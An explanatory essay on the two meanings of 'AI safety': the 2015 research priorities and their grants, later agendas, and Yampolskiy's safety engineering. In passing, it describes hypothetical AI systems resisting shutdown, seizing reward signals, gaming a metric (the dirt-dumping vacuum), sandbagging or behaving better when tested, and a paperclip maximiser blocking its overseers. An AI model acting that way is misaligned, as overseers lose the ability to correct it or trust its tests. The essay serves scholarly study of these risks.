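# The two meanings of "AI safety": a research agenda and the engineering of safety mechanisms

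## The two meanings and the terms they rest on

"AI safety" commonly refers to efforts to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI), including technical research, the design of particular systems and, increasingly, public policy. The phrase now appears in the names of government institutes and international reports, but people use it to mean different things, and two of its meanings come from different traditions.

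In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) compare their programme with earlier "AI safety research agendas", including *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015). They use "AI safety" for a set of questions that researchers study. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Yampolskiy (2013) describes the "grand challenge of AI safety engineering" as developing safety mechanisms for machines that redesign themselves. Here the phrase refers to something an engineer builds into a machine.

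As a research agenda, AI safety is a set of questions that people study to make AI robust and beneficial. As engineering, it is the design of mechanisms that keep an AI system controllable, predictable and free of unintended side effects.

### A field, a property or a device

The phrase can also name a field of study, a property of a system, or a set of devices and procedures. Yampolskiy's paper uses all three senses. He means a field when he calls for journals and conferences devoted to "AI safety research", and a property when he asks that each generation of a self-improving machine supply a proof "of its safety". He means a device when he worries about whether a "safety mechanism" in the first design will still work after thousands of redesigns.

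Whether a system is safe is a separate question from how much safety research exists or which safety mechanisms the system has. The research field can double in size without making any system safer, because companies don't have to use what researchers publish. A program that only sorts mail can be safe without any safety mechanisms because it has so little power to do harm. A machine with monitors, filters and an off switch can still be dangerous if it gets around them.

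Much of the disagreement about AI safety comes from confusing the three. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, Yampolskiy said that fully autonomous machines can never be safe. This is consistent with his proposal for a science of AI safety, because he denies that such machines can have the property of safety but still defends the field. He thinks engineers can make limited systems safer and that confinement may at least delay problems from stronger ones.

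An objection in *AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, invites the same confusion. The argument is that "AI safety" is a poor name for the work of making advanced AI turn out well, because staying up is part of what it is to build a bridge, and nobody has a separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that stay up. The objection applies to safety as a separate field but not to safety as a property, since engineers do inspect bridges and close the unsafe ones.

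"AI safety" can be ambiguous even within a single sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) write that ideas from cybersecurity experts can improve "AI Safety". Those ideas might improve the research, the machines, or both, but evidence of better research would not by itself show that the machines are better.

In its agenda meaning, the term "AI safety" primarily names a research field, while in its engineering meaning it names devices and procedures, as well as the craft of designing them. People in both traditions want AI systems to be safe, so they can talk for a long time before noticing that they disagree about what counts as working on AI safety.

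### The basic terms

The terms "robust" and "beneficial" come from the 2015 priorities. Russell and colleagues call a system robust if its benefits are guaranteed, meaning that it reliably does what its users want. This is broader than the usual sense in machine learning. For example, in *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe research on "adversarial robustness" as work on how well a model withstands inputs altered to make it fail, which is only one part of robustness in the 2015 sense.

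A beneficial system is good for society as a whole. Suppose a firm installs software that does its clerical work exactly as the managers hoped, and a thousand clerks lose their jobs. The software is robust, but whether it is beneficial depends on what happens to the clerks and who gets the savings. This is why the 2015 priorities include labour-market forecasting and policy on unemployment. A system that harms nobody but also helps nobody is not beneficial.

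A side effect is a change to the world that a system causes while pursuing its task and that nobody asked for. It differs from a breakdown because the system still does what it was told. For example, a robot sent to fetch a parcel may flatten a flower bed by taking the shortest route, because its instructions didn't mention protecting the flowers.

The control problem is the question of how people can keep the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system, especially one more capable than they are. Russell and colleagues phrase it as "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The problem can arise even if the system isn't hostile. If a system picks whatever actions best complete its task, avoiding shutdown becomes a natural subgoal, because it can't complete the task once someone switches it off.

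Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, counts a system as aligned if its behaviour fits the values of some chosen party, which could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. The definition leaves open whose values those should be, so a system that helps a swindler defraud people can still count as aligned.

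Machine ethics is the project of building machines that make moral judgements themselves. It overlaps with alignment, but an aligned machine has to pursue what people intend rather than work out for itself what is right. Yampolskiy proposed safety engineering as a better approach than machine ethics, partly because people do not agree on one moral code to put into a machine.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term is narrower than "catastrophic risk", which covers any harm on a very large scale. Critch and Krueger focus on extinction because it is fairly concrete and almost everyone agrees that it would be bad.

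A famous thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom brings several of these terms together. He imagined a machine, far more intelligent than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. As Burden retells it, the machine concludes that it should turn the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and that it should prevent its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Its makers had a different goal in mind, so alignment has failed. The overseers cannot stop it, which is the control problem. Everyone dies as a side effect, which is an existential catastrophe. The example shows that a harmless-sounding instruction can be enough to cause disaster if a powerful system follows it literally, though it is deliberately absurd and does not show that anyone will build such a machine.

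### How the label spread

People worked on these problems for years under other names. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Burden recounts that it set out to build a safe advanced AI and only later turned to studying the dangers of such a system. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose actions are, on the whole, benevolent and beneficial to humanity.

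Machine ethics developed at the same time, mostly among academic philosophers and computer scientists. An older encyclopedia article, *Machine ethics*, mentions a 2005 symposium on the subject and the book *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in 2009. By the time Yampolskiy surveyed the field, there were also roboethics, computational ethics, machine morals, cyborg ethics and several more. He thought this abundance was misleading and complained that most of the papers did little more than repeat that machines need ethics and argue over which ethics to choose.

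He presented "AI safety engineering" as an alternative at a 2011 conference, and the paper appeared in the proceedings two years later. The name caught on, at least among people with similar worries. MIRI (2014) was using it by August of that year, in an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can act across arbitrary domains instead of one narrow task. The essay gives reasons to doubt that the safety problems of AGI merely extend those of narrow AI.

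Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and drew wide press coverage, along with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. A 2015 conference on the future of AI led to the research priorities and an open letter that gathered more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described their aim as "robust and beneficial", but others filed their paper under "AI safety". The label appeared in a prominent title in 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper addresses the unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from poor design, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit it with helping to set the field's early technical agenda.

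Usage continued to vary afterwards. Everitt, Lea and Hutter, in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, surveyed "the emerging field of AGI safety", a name that excludes ordinary software. The workshop paper *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* uses "AI safety" more broadly, to cover every danger and harmful effect that AI might have. The question-and-answer site AISafety.info, in *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, defines AI safety as preventing harm from AI, but adds that the phrase often refers to existential risks and that the site uses it in that sense.

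### Krueger's account of 2015

David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 research programme and later a founding research director at the United Kingdom's AI safety institute, has suggested why this label prevailed. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that people adopted "AI safety" around 2015 in what he sees as an effort to make work on existential risk legitimate by broadening the subject. Once it also included, say, keeping self-driving cars from crashing, researchers could work on it without seeming to believe in science fiction. He thinks the move partly worked. Yarin Gal, who directed research at the institute alongside him, described his own work as AI safety but not as "AI existential safety".

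This is one participant's recollection, and a recollection of other people's motives at that. The writings of the period bear out some of it.

It is easy to show that people wanted respectability. Yampolskiy looked forward to mainstream academic venues accepting work on AI safety, and he expected more scientists to take part once they could publish there. But in the same few pages he argued that AGI could leave humanity "subject to extinction". He sought acceptance while openly making the most alarming claim, so his case supports the motive that Krueger describes but not the method.

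Russell and colleagues also cover a broad range of topics, from unemployment and driverless cars to superintelligent machines, and in their conclusion they protest against critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI". A broad list of topics would have helped them answer that charge. But they also discuss loss of control openly, and the economic effects of AI are worth studying in their own right. The paper fits Krueger's account but doesn't show why anyone chose a particular word.

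The preface to Critch and Krueger is hardly independent support, since Krueger is again the source. In it, they write that existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, that sensational reporting put some academics off, and that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly at length. The preface also offers a more innocent explanation. Most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, and researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems because they are concrete. That habit would have produced papers about cleaning robots and cars even without a strategy.

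The dates are slight evidence against Krueger's account, or at least against a strong reading of it. The phrase "AI safety" was in print before 2015, and MIRI was already comparing the safety of narrow AI with the safety of AGI in 2014. A broad sense of the phrase may therefore have spread in 2015, but it is unlikely to have been invented then. Most likely, people who worried about extinction did want a respectable name and found that a broad one served them well. None of these texts records a decision to broaden the term for that purpose.

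### Christiano's nesting of safety, control and alignment

By 2016 the field had several overlapping names. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021), treated three of them as increasingly specific problems, each inside the one before, in his blog post *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (Christiano, 2016). A short machine-written summary in an online bibliography describes the scheme as follows.

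Safety is the broadest of the three terms and covers all the problems connected with the risks of AI, especially powerful AI. Control is the part of safety that deals with getting AI systems to attempt the right thing and keeping them from pursuing the wrong one. Value alignment is the part of control that deals with understanding how to create systems that align with human preferences.

If a criminal uses an obedient AI system to write a computer virus, that is a safety problem, but under this scheme it is hardly a control problem, because the system is trying to do what its user asked. A system that pursues a high score instead of the result the score was supposed to measure is a control problem. Research on how a machine could learn people's preferences by watching their behavior belongs to value alignment.

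"Control" was then Christiano's main word for his own subject. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation Tegmark presided over. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano describes the control problem as narrowing the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to our values and how well they can contribute to other values. If machines become superb at raising a company's sales but remain poor at helping people live as they wish, the gap is wide, and every increase in the machines' power favours sales.

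Others have since used the same words differently. In the textbook of the French AI safety centre CeSIA, control means the mechanisms that restrain a system if it acts against human interests, such as monitoring, physical or virtual barriers and a kill switch, while alignment means preventing the conflict by design. Control in Christiano's 2016 sense concerns what a machine attempts, whereas CeSIA's sense concerns what people can do once it has attempted the wrong thing. Arbital uses "alignment" for the whole research field and describes "control problem" as too adversarial, as if the system were already pointed the wrong way and someone had to wrestle with it. Alignment is thus the narrowest of Christiano's three terms and the broadest of Arbital's, while CeSIA treats alignment and control as different ways of preventing the same harm.

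## AI safety as a research agenda

The use of "AI safety" to mean a research agenda is based largely on a ten-page article in *AI Magazine*, in which Russell and colleagues list research that could help make AI robust and beneficial. They describe their lists as examples and warn twice against treating them as complete. The article therefore offers many research topics without defining the limits of a field.

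### The conference and the open letter

The article grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, included in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), gave half a day each to the economic impact of AI, the prospects for human-level AI, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine would rapidly and repeatedly improve itself. A joke from the programme reappears in the article with slightly different numbers. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes.

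Shortly after the conference, the institute published an open letter with the research priorities attached. In the letter, Russell and colleagues observe that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that work the same way whatever they are used for. A route-planning program, for instance, works equally well for an ambulance crew and for burglars. Russell and colleagues recommend more research on ensuring that increasingly capable systems do what people want.

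The signatories included the founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy had already proposed his safety engineering, and his signature suggests that he did not see the agenda as competing with it. Russell and colleagues cite his work on confining AI systems.

The letter was easy to sign because signatories had to agree only that such research was important and timely, and that some of it could start at once. Someone who thought superintelligence impossible could sign out of concern about driverless cars. The long list of names is good evidence that AI researchers found the questions respectable, but it doesn't show which questions they thought mattered most.

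### The short-term list

Russell and colleagues divide their short-term priorities into economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. Others concern remedies, such as educational reform, tax changes and a basic income. Russell and colleagues also ask what allows people to flourish without paid work, and suggest studying ancient aristocrats and present-day citizens of Qatar. They doubt that GDP per head would still be a good guide to policy in a heavily automated economy.

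The research agenda includes legal and ethical questions, such as who should be liable when an autonomous vehicle causes harm, and how such a vehicle should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. It also includes whether anyone can define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons, and how the right to privacy should apply to systems that can interpret phone calls and camera footage.

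Many of these questions would remain even if every machine worked perfectly. Russell and colleagues ask, for example, whether autonomous weapons would make governments less reluctant to go to war. A weapon that reliably hit its intended target might reduce that reluctance more than an inaccurate one. No improvement to the weapon's safety mechanisms would answer this question, and the agenda meaning extends furthest beyond the engineering meaning on questions of this kind.

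### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science is closer to what an engineer would recognise. Russell and colleagues sort it by the ways in which a system can fail:

- Verification is about proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is about whether a system that meets its formal requirements still has unwanted behaviours and consequences. ("Did I build the right system?")
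- Security is about preventing unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system.
- Control is about keeping meaningful human control once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

For example, a driverless delivery van might have software that must keep it within the speed limit. Verification would show that the software never orders a speed above the limit on its map. Validity concerns whether keeping to the limit is enough, since the legal speed may be far too fast on an icy road. Security would stop people from tampering with the map. Control would let a person stop the van if all of this fails.

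Programmers can already verify some software to a very high standard. Russell and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. But the seL4 team knew what kind of machine their code would run on, while a robot's designer knows only part of the environment in which it will work. One way round this is to prove the weaker claim that the robot acts correctly given what it knows.

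Learning makes verification harder still, because the system's final behaviour depends on data that the designer has not seen. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system errs in at most a fraction ε of new cases. In the simplest textbook setting, where one of N candidate rules is exactly right, (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For a rule with a million yes-or-no settings and an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 700 million examples. The guarantee also assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Russell and colleagues consider such assumptions somewhat unrealistic and the sample sizes prohibitive.

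The short-term work on control mostly concerns vehicles and weapons. A person may have to approve each action ("in the loop") or may supervise and step in when necessary ("on the loop"). In both cases, designers have to plan how control passes from the system to the person. A driver who has been reading for an hour cannot take the wheel safely in half a second, so the system must detect early that the driver will have to take over.

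### What a proof leaves open

Russell and colleagues give a verification theorem the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", or φ ⇒ ψ. They point out that a system with such a proof can still turn out badly in two ways.

The assumptions may be false. Suppose φ includes the claim that the van's map shows the correct speed limits, and ψ is the claim that the van obeys those limits. If the council lowers a limit and nobody updates the map, the van will break the law even though the proof contains no mistake.

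The requirements may also be wrong. Russell and colleagues illustrate this with a robot vacuum cleaner from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. The robot's task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its dirt container, so it dumps its dirt on the floor, cleans it up and dumps it again. In a room with 10 grams of dirt, cleaning the floor once scores 10 grams, while a robot that then dumps and re-collects the same dirt 20 times scores 210. Proving that the robot maximises the dirt it collects would therefore prove that it behaves this way. The article's remedy is to base the requirement on how clean the floor is.

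Russell and colleagues add that the requirement ψ is sometimes harmful only because the assumption φ is false. The vacuum cleaner also fits this description if its designer assumed that dirt never returns to the floor once the robot has picked it up. Under that assumption, collecting the most dirt is the same as leaving the cleanest floor. The designer could then repair the robot by removing its ability to dump dirt, which makes the assumption true, instead of rewriting the requirement. Rewriting seems better, since the robot might find some other way to make dirt. But a cleanliness requirement also has gaps, because a robot could satisfy it by locking the family out of the house.

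Russell and colleagues think it is impossible to prove that the requirement ψ is itself right, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. If somebody wrote one, the same doubt would arise about that definition. At some point a person has to judge whether the requirement expresses what people want.

Researchers at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, who later received money under the same agenda, went further in their criticism. In a project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, they argue that proofs about self-improving machines depend on such unrealistic assumptions that they do not prove "much at all". They proposed letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep only those that experience supported. Their criticism is too harsh on verification in general, since the proofs about seL4, for example,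 rest on fairly modest assumptions. Even for a robot, a sound proof is useful after an accident, because it narrows the search for the cause to a false assumption or a bad requirement. The criticism is much stronger for machines that redesign themselves and act in the open world, where φ would have to describe almost everything. Testing by experience has the opposite weakness, because a change can look harmless for years before a situation arises in which it does harm.

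### The long-term list

The second half of the article covers systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues use the same four headings, but the problems under them are more unusual.

Self-modification creates a new difficulty for verification. Suppose a machine may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one has to show that whatever its successor proves is true. This requires showing that the successor's reasoning is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous action is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot prove the safety of a successor that reasons as powerfully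 as it does, at least in this straightforward way. Russell and colleagues leave open whether there is a way around the problem.

Under validity, they discuss how to give a powerful system the right goals. They think writing the goals down looks hopeless. Nobody can translate even existing law into a mathematical goal, and a literal translation would work badly because legislators rely on people to apply the law with common sense. Rewarding the system for good results is also risky, since a capable enough system might seize control of the reward signal. A third option is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by watching what they do.

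For security, Russell and colleagues suggest "containers" to hold AI systems whose behaviour nobody yet trusts. The threat here comes from the system itself as well as from outside attackers. Control becomes harder because a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources. They propose research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist correction, and on goals of limited scope.

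Several of these long-term topics are recognisably about safety mechanisms, such as a container or a system designed not to resist being switched off. The agenda adds a call for research into whether such mechanisms are possible, years before anyone needs to build them.

### The home-insurance argument

In 2015 many AI researchers thought that human-level AI was far away, so Russell and colleagues had to explain why anyone should work on it already. They compare the research to home insurance. Their argument is only a few sentences long, and it goes roughly like this:

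1. Some researchers are trying to build systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, and success would have a major impact on society.
2. The probability that they succeed in the foreseeable future is not negligible.
3. A modest expense is justified if it protects against a serious loss whose probability is not negligible, as when people insure their homes against fire.
4. Research now would give some protection if such systems arrived.
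5. A modest investment in that research is therefore justified.

They leave the fourth premise unstated and support the second with the poor record of confident denials. Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1956 the Astronomer Royal, Richard Woolley, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". The argument requires only that nobody can be sure the probability is close to zero, and these two cases are reasonable evidence for that. The examples don't show that the probability is high, because two cases can't establish how often experts are wrong, and anyone could draw up a similar list of inventions that experts promised and never delivered.

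The argument was also meant to persuade sceptics. Russell and colleagues quote an earlier panel, which AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, convened in 2008–09. Its members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, but they shared a sense that more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

The weak point of the comparison with home insurance is its unstated premise that the spending would reduce the loss. On a simple calculation, spending is worthwhile if p × r × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the bad event, L is the loss it would cause, r is the share of that loss that the spending would prevent or make good, and c is the cost. A homeowner knows r in advance because the insurance contract fixes it. In 2015 nobody knew r for research on superhuman AI, and it could have been zero. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making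 organisation that helped to pay for the research, said the most significant risk of its grant was that the work might "simply turn out not to contribute usefully" to the field.

Safety research has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, but researchers who wait will know more about the systems they are dealing with. Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford received a grant to study how to divide effort between near-term and long-term problems, and his summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives reasons on each side. Superintelligent systems were probably many years away and would probably have different designs from those of 2015, which might favour building up the field's long-term capabilities. But people are better at answering more immediate questions. More people could also take up the long-term problems later, whereas work on near-term problems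 had to happen now or not at all.

In a grant proposal, a research team at MIRI defended early theoretical work by comparing it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's. He derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could reach space, and his simplified theory helped later engineers build real rockets. The comparison shows that early theory can be useful, but not that it usually will be. Tsiolkovsky also had the advantage that Newton's laws would apply to whatever rocket people eventually built.

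The insurance argument justifies some spending, particularly on work such as verification that is useful whether or not superhuman AI arrives. But it is not enough to determine how much to spend or which long-term projects to choose, because both depend on r.

### How "AI safety" became the name

Neither the article nor the open letter contains the phrase "AI safety". Russell and colleagues write about "safety-critical" systems and once about "long-term safety", but their name for the work is "robust and beneficial". Other people began calling it "AI safety" almost immediately.

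Musk was among the first to describe the letter as being about AI safety. When he promised $10 million for research in January 2015, he explained that "all these leading AI researchers" were "saying that AI safety is important", although they had not used those words. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, used the term more narrowly. Its account of the Puerto Rico conference listed "AI safety researchers" as one group of guests alongside lawyers, economists and other AI researchers. By August, the term had spread to nearly everything discussed at the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) called all 37 of the teams the institute had chosen to fund "AI safety research teams", although some of them worked on law or economics.

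It is uncertain who first cited the article as defining a field called AI safety. Open Philanthropy came close in its account of the 2015 grants, which refers to "the nascent field of AI safety research" and cites the priorities document as expanding on research in the area. But the account describes a funding programme and does not offer the article as a definition. In 2020, Critch and Krueger counted the article among earlier AI safety agendas, though they may well have been following common usage.

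Other writers trace the field to a different text. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning their concerns into a technical agenda. The starting point affects whether research on unemployment counts as part of the field. *Concrete Problems* is about machines that misbehave, so someone who starts the history there will regard such research as a related but separate subject, although Russell and colleagues put it first on their list.

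### What the 2015 grants paid for

The institute interpreted the agenda broadly in its grants. Its call for proposals repeated the four robustness questions and added law, economics, education and policy. Very roughly, it expected to spend half the money on computer science, 20 per cent on policy, 15 per cent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 per cent on education. Research that only made AI more capable was ineligible.

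Nearly 300 applicants responded, and on 1 July 2015 the institute announced that it planned to give about $7 million to 37 teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Some projects fit the robustness headings neatly. Alex Aiken proposed to build software that draws conclusions from uncertain evidence and comes with formal proofs that it does so correctly, which is a form of verification. Owain Evans wanted to infer people's preferences from their choices even when they procrastinate or act on impulse. This bears on validity, because a system that takes every choice at face value would conclude that a smoker who keeps failing to quit does not want to quit. Thomas Dietterich planned algorithms that would recognise unfamiliar situations, rule out unsafe actions before pursuing their goals, and ask people for help.

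Other projects had little to do with building safer machines. Peter Asaro studied legal liability for the actions of autonomous systems, and Michael Webb studied how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial. A study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control received $136,000, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. Vincent Conitzer's team set out to build a system that could make plausible moral judgements. This is machine ethics, which Yampolskiy had hoped safety engineering would replace.

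The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a research centre for AI strategy and policy under Bostrom, with Oxford and Cambridge as partners. This was more than a fifth of the total, so policy received at least the share the institute had expected. Four conference and education grants totalled about $450,000, or about 6 per cent, well below the 15 per cent expected. One of them paid for a programme to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers. The programme counts as AI safety in the research-agenda sense because it might improve the research, but an engineer would probably not call it a safety mechanism.

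The institute could choose only from the proposals it received, so its selection did not purely reflect its priorities. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, noted that some strong applicants had withdrawn, possibly because the grants were small for the effort of applying. It thought these withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. In hindsight, that looks like a serious gap, because deep learning underlies today's most capable systems.

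It is difficult to say what the money achieved. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, but these figures only measure activity. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about proposals that were nominally about safety but let researchers continue work they would have done anyway. A broad agenda makes this easy because many existing projects already resemble something on it. Open Philanthropy's assessment was not independent. It had paid for part of the programme, and one of the two staff members whose impressions it relied on, Daniel Dewey, had co-written the 2015 article and helped to run the grants before joining Open Philanthropy.

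### What later agendas kept and dropped

Later agendas of this kind were usually narrower. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, covers only machine learning and groups its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, with no heading for labour markets or liability law.

The closest successor to the 2015 priorities is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Russell and Tegmark were on the meeting's planning committee. The paper divides the subject into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It covers only technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI such as chatbots and the agents built on the same models, and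 explicitly excludes research on AI policy.

A second meeting, held on 17–19 May 2026 according to IMDA, the Singaporean government body for digital industries and media, produced a revised version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth part on societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand failures and misuse that were not prevented. The table compares the place of each topic in the three agendas.

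| Topic | 2015 priorities | 2025 Singapore Consensus | 2026 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | One of four robustness headings | Section under system development | Section under system development |
| Validity in the 2015 sense | One of four robustness headings | Now "validation", alongside specification | Now "validation", alongside specification |
| Control of running systems | One of four robustness headings | One of three main parts | One of four main parts |
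| Labour markets | First item on the short-term list | One of several impacts to measure | No heading of its own |
| Autonomous weapons, machine ethics | Separate items under law and ethics | No heading | No heading |
| Assessment of risks | No heading | One of three main parts | One of four main parts |
| Societal resilience | No heading | Section under control | One of four main parts |

The computer science in the 2015 text has lasted best. The 2025 text by Song and colleagues still explains verification and validation with the old questions about building the system right and building the right system. But it uses "validity" in a different sense from the 2015 text, to mean how well a test measures what it claims to measure. A test of honesty that rewards polite phrasing lacks validity in this new sense, however good the system being tested is.

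The 2025 agenda retains less of the earlier research on social questions. In 2015 the agenda included both forecasting unemployment and deciding what to do about it. Song and colleagues keep labour, along with privacy and misinformation, among the effects that researchers should measure, but they exclude policy research. Designing unemployment insurance, for example, was part of the 2015 agenda but falls outside theirs. They do not dismiss policy, and they stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for safety.

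In 2015, the economic worry was that automation would succeed and leave people without work. The focus had changed by 2026. Bengio and colleagues include a policy summary with a heading on AI agents in the economy, and it focuses mainly on firms' hesitation to adopt agents they consider unreliable or insecure. The research it recommends includes confining agents so that their mistakes do not spread and defending them against hidden instructions.

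Most of the new topics come from systems that did not exist in 2015. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so it largely loses control, in the 2015 sense, when it releases the weights. The new emphasis on resilience comes partly from this loss of control and partly from the growth of misuse, including cyberattacks and sexual abuse images.

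Testing itself has also become a problem. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and may hide what they can do or behave better than they otherwise would. Developers also use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests, which makes the supervision harder for people to check. The long-term list of 2015 covered the general problem of keeping control of capable systems, but it had no heading for systems that might mislead their testers.

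The 2026 document also has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. They include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that others can audit, and making sure that people can interrupt it. These are instructions for builders and operators, so they fit the engineering meaning more than the research agenda. Bengio and colleagues include them because, they write, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

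## AI safety as an engineering discipline

Engineers on railways and in chemical plants were limiting what machines could reach, recording what they did and fitting stop buttons long before anyone built an AI agent. When Yampolskiy called for "AI safety engineering", he was thinking of machines more intelligent than their makers, and he borrowed more from computer security and moral philosophy than from industrial safety engineering. His proposal and industrial safety engineering both contribute to the engineering meaning of "AI safety", but they set different standards for calling a machine safe.

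### The case against machine ethics

Yampolskiy has objections to machine ethics beyond the lack of an agreed moral code. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox add that a machine that copied human morality would also copy human failings. They discuss a "Moral Turing Test", which a machine passes if it can predict how people would answer moral questions. A competent swindler would pass, because the test measures knowledge of what people think is right, not the desire to act on it. They also distrust rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, because no list of rules covers every situation and the rules can interact to leave unnoticed loopholes.

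In the interview that MIRI published, Yampolskiy also argues that people who let machines make moral decisions about them may never get that authority back, and that they have no way to punish a machine for deciding badly. He compares the result to an immortal dictator whom nobody can prosecute. He would rather treat an AI system as a product and ask whether it follows its formal specification.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a military drone. A drone that fires at will has to decide which people to kill, whereas a drone with a person in the loop can find possible targets and leave the decision to its operator. He admits that real cases are less clear-cut. If a drone picks five people out of a crowd of 200 for its operator to review, it has already excluded the other 195.

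The best reply on behalf of machine ethics is that a machine that acts in the world makes choices that matter morally, whether or not anyone calls it a moral agent. Software that sends out ambulances needs some way to choose between a child with a broken leg and an old man with chest pains when only one ambulance is free. If its designers refuse to put any ethics into it, it may send the ambulance to whoever called first, which is also a moral rule, though a poor one. Yampolskiy could respond that people wrote the rule and remain responsible for it, which is what he wants. That response works as long as the designers foresaw the case, but a machine with more freedom will meet more cases they did not foresee, and then it needs something like moral judgement of its own.

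In the interview, Muehlhauser called the two approaches complementary, because safety engineering might be enough for limited systems but a fully autonomous machine would need goals that match what people want. Yampolskiy agreed about the limits of safety engineering but concluded that nobody should build fully autonomous machines, though he expected that somebody would. When Muehlhauser asked whether this left any winning option, Yampolskiy said he saw no permanent, completely safe one. His argument is a good reason to keep life-and-death decisions with people wherever people can make them, but it doesn't show that safety engineering can replace machine ethics once a machine has to act alone.

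### A proof for every redesign

Yampolskiy sets a strict requirement that a self-improving machine keep proving its own safety. In his paper with Fox, the proof would ideally also cover each upgrade, and outsiders could check it.

A reason to demand near-certainty that each redesign is safe is that a risk an engineer would accept for a single upgrade becomes far too high over a long series of them. Suppose each redesign has a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping the machine safe, independently of the others. After 1,000 redesigns, the chance that the machine is still safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000, it is below 1 per cent.

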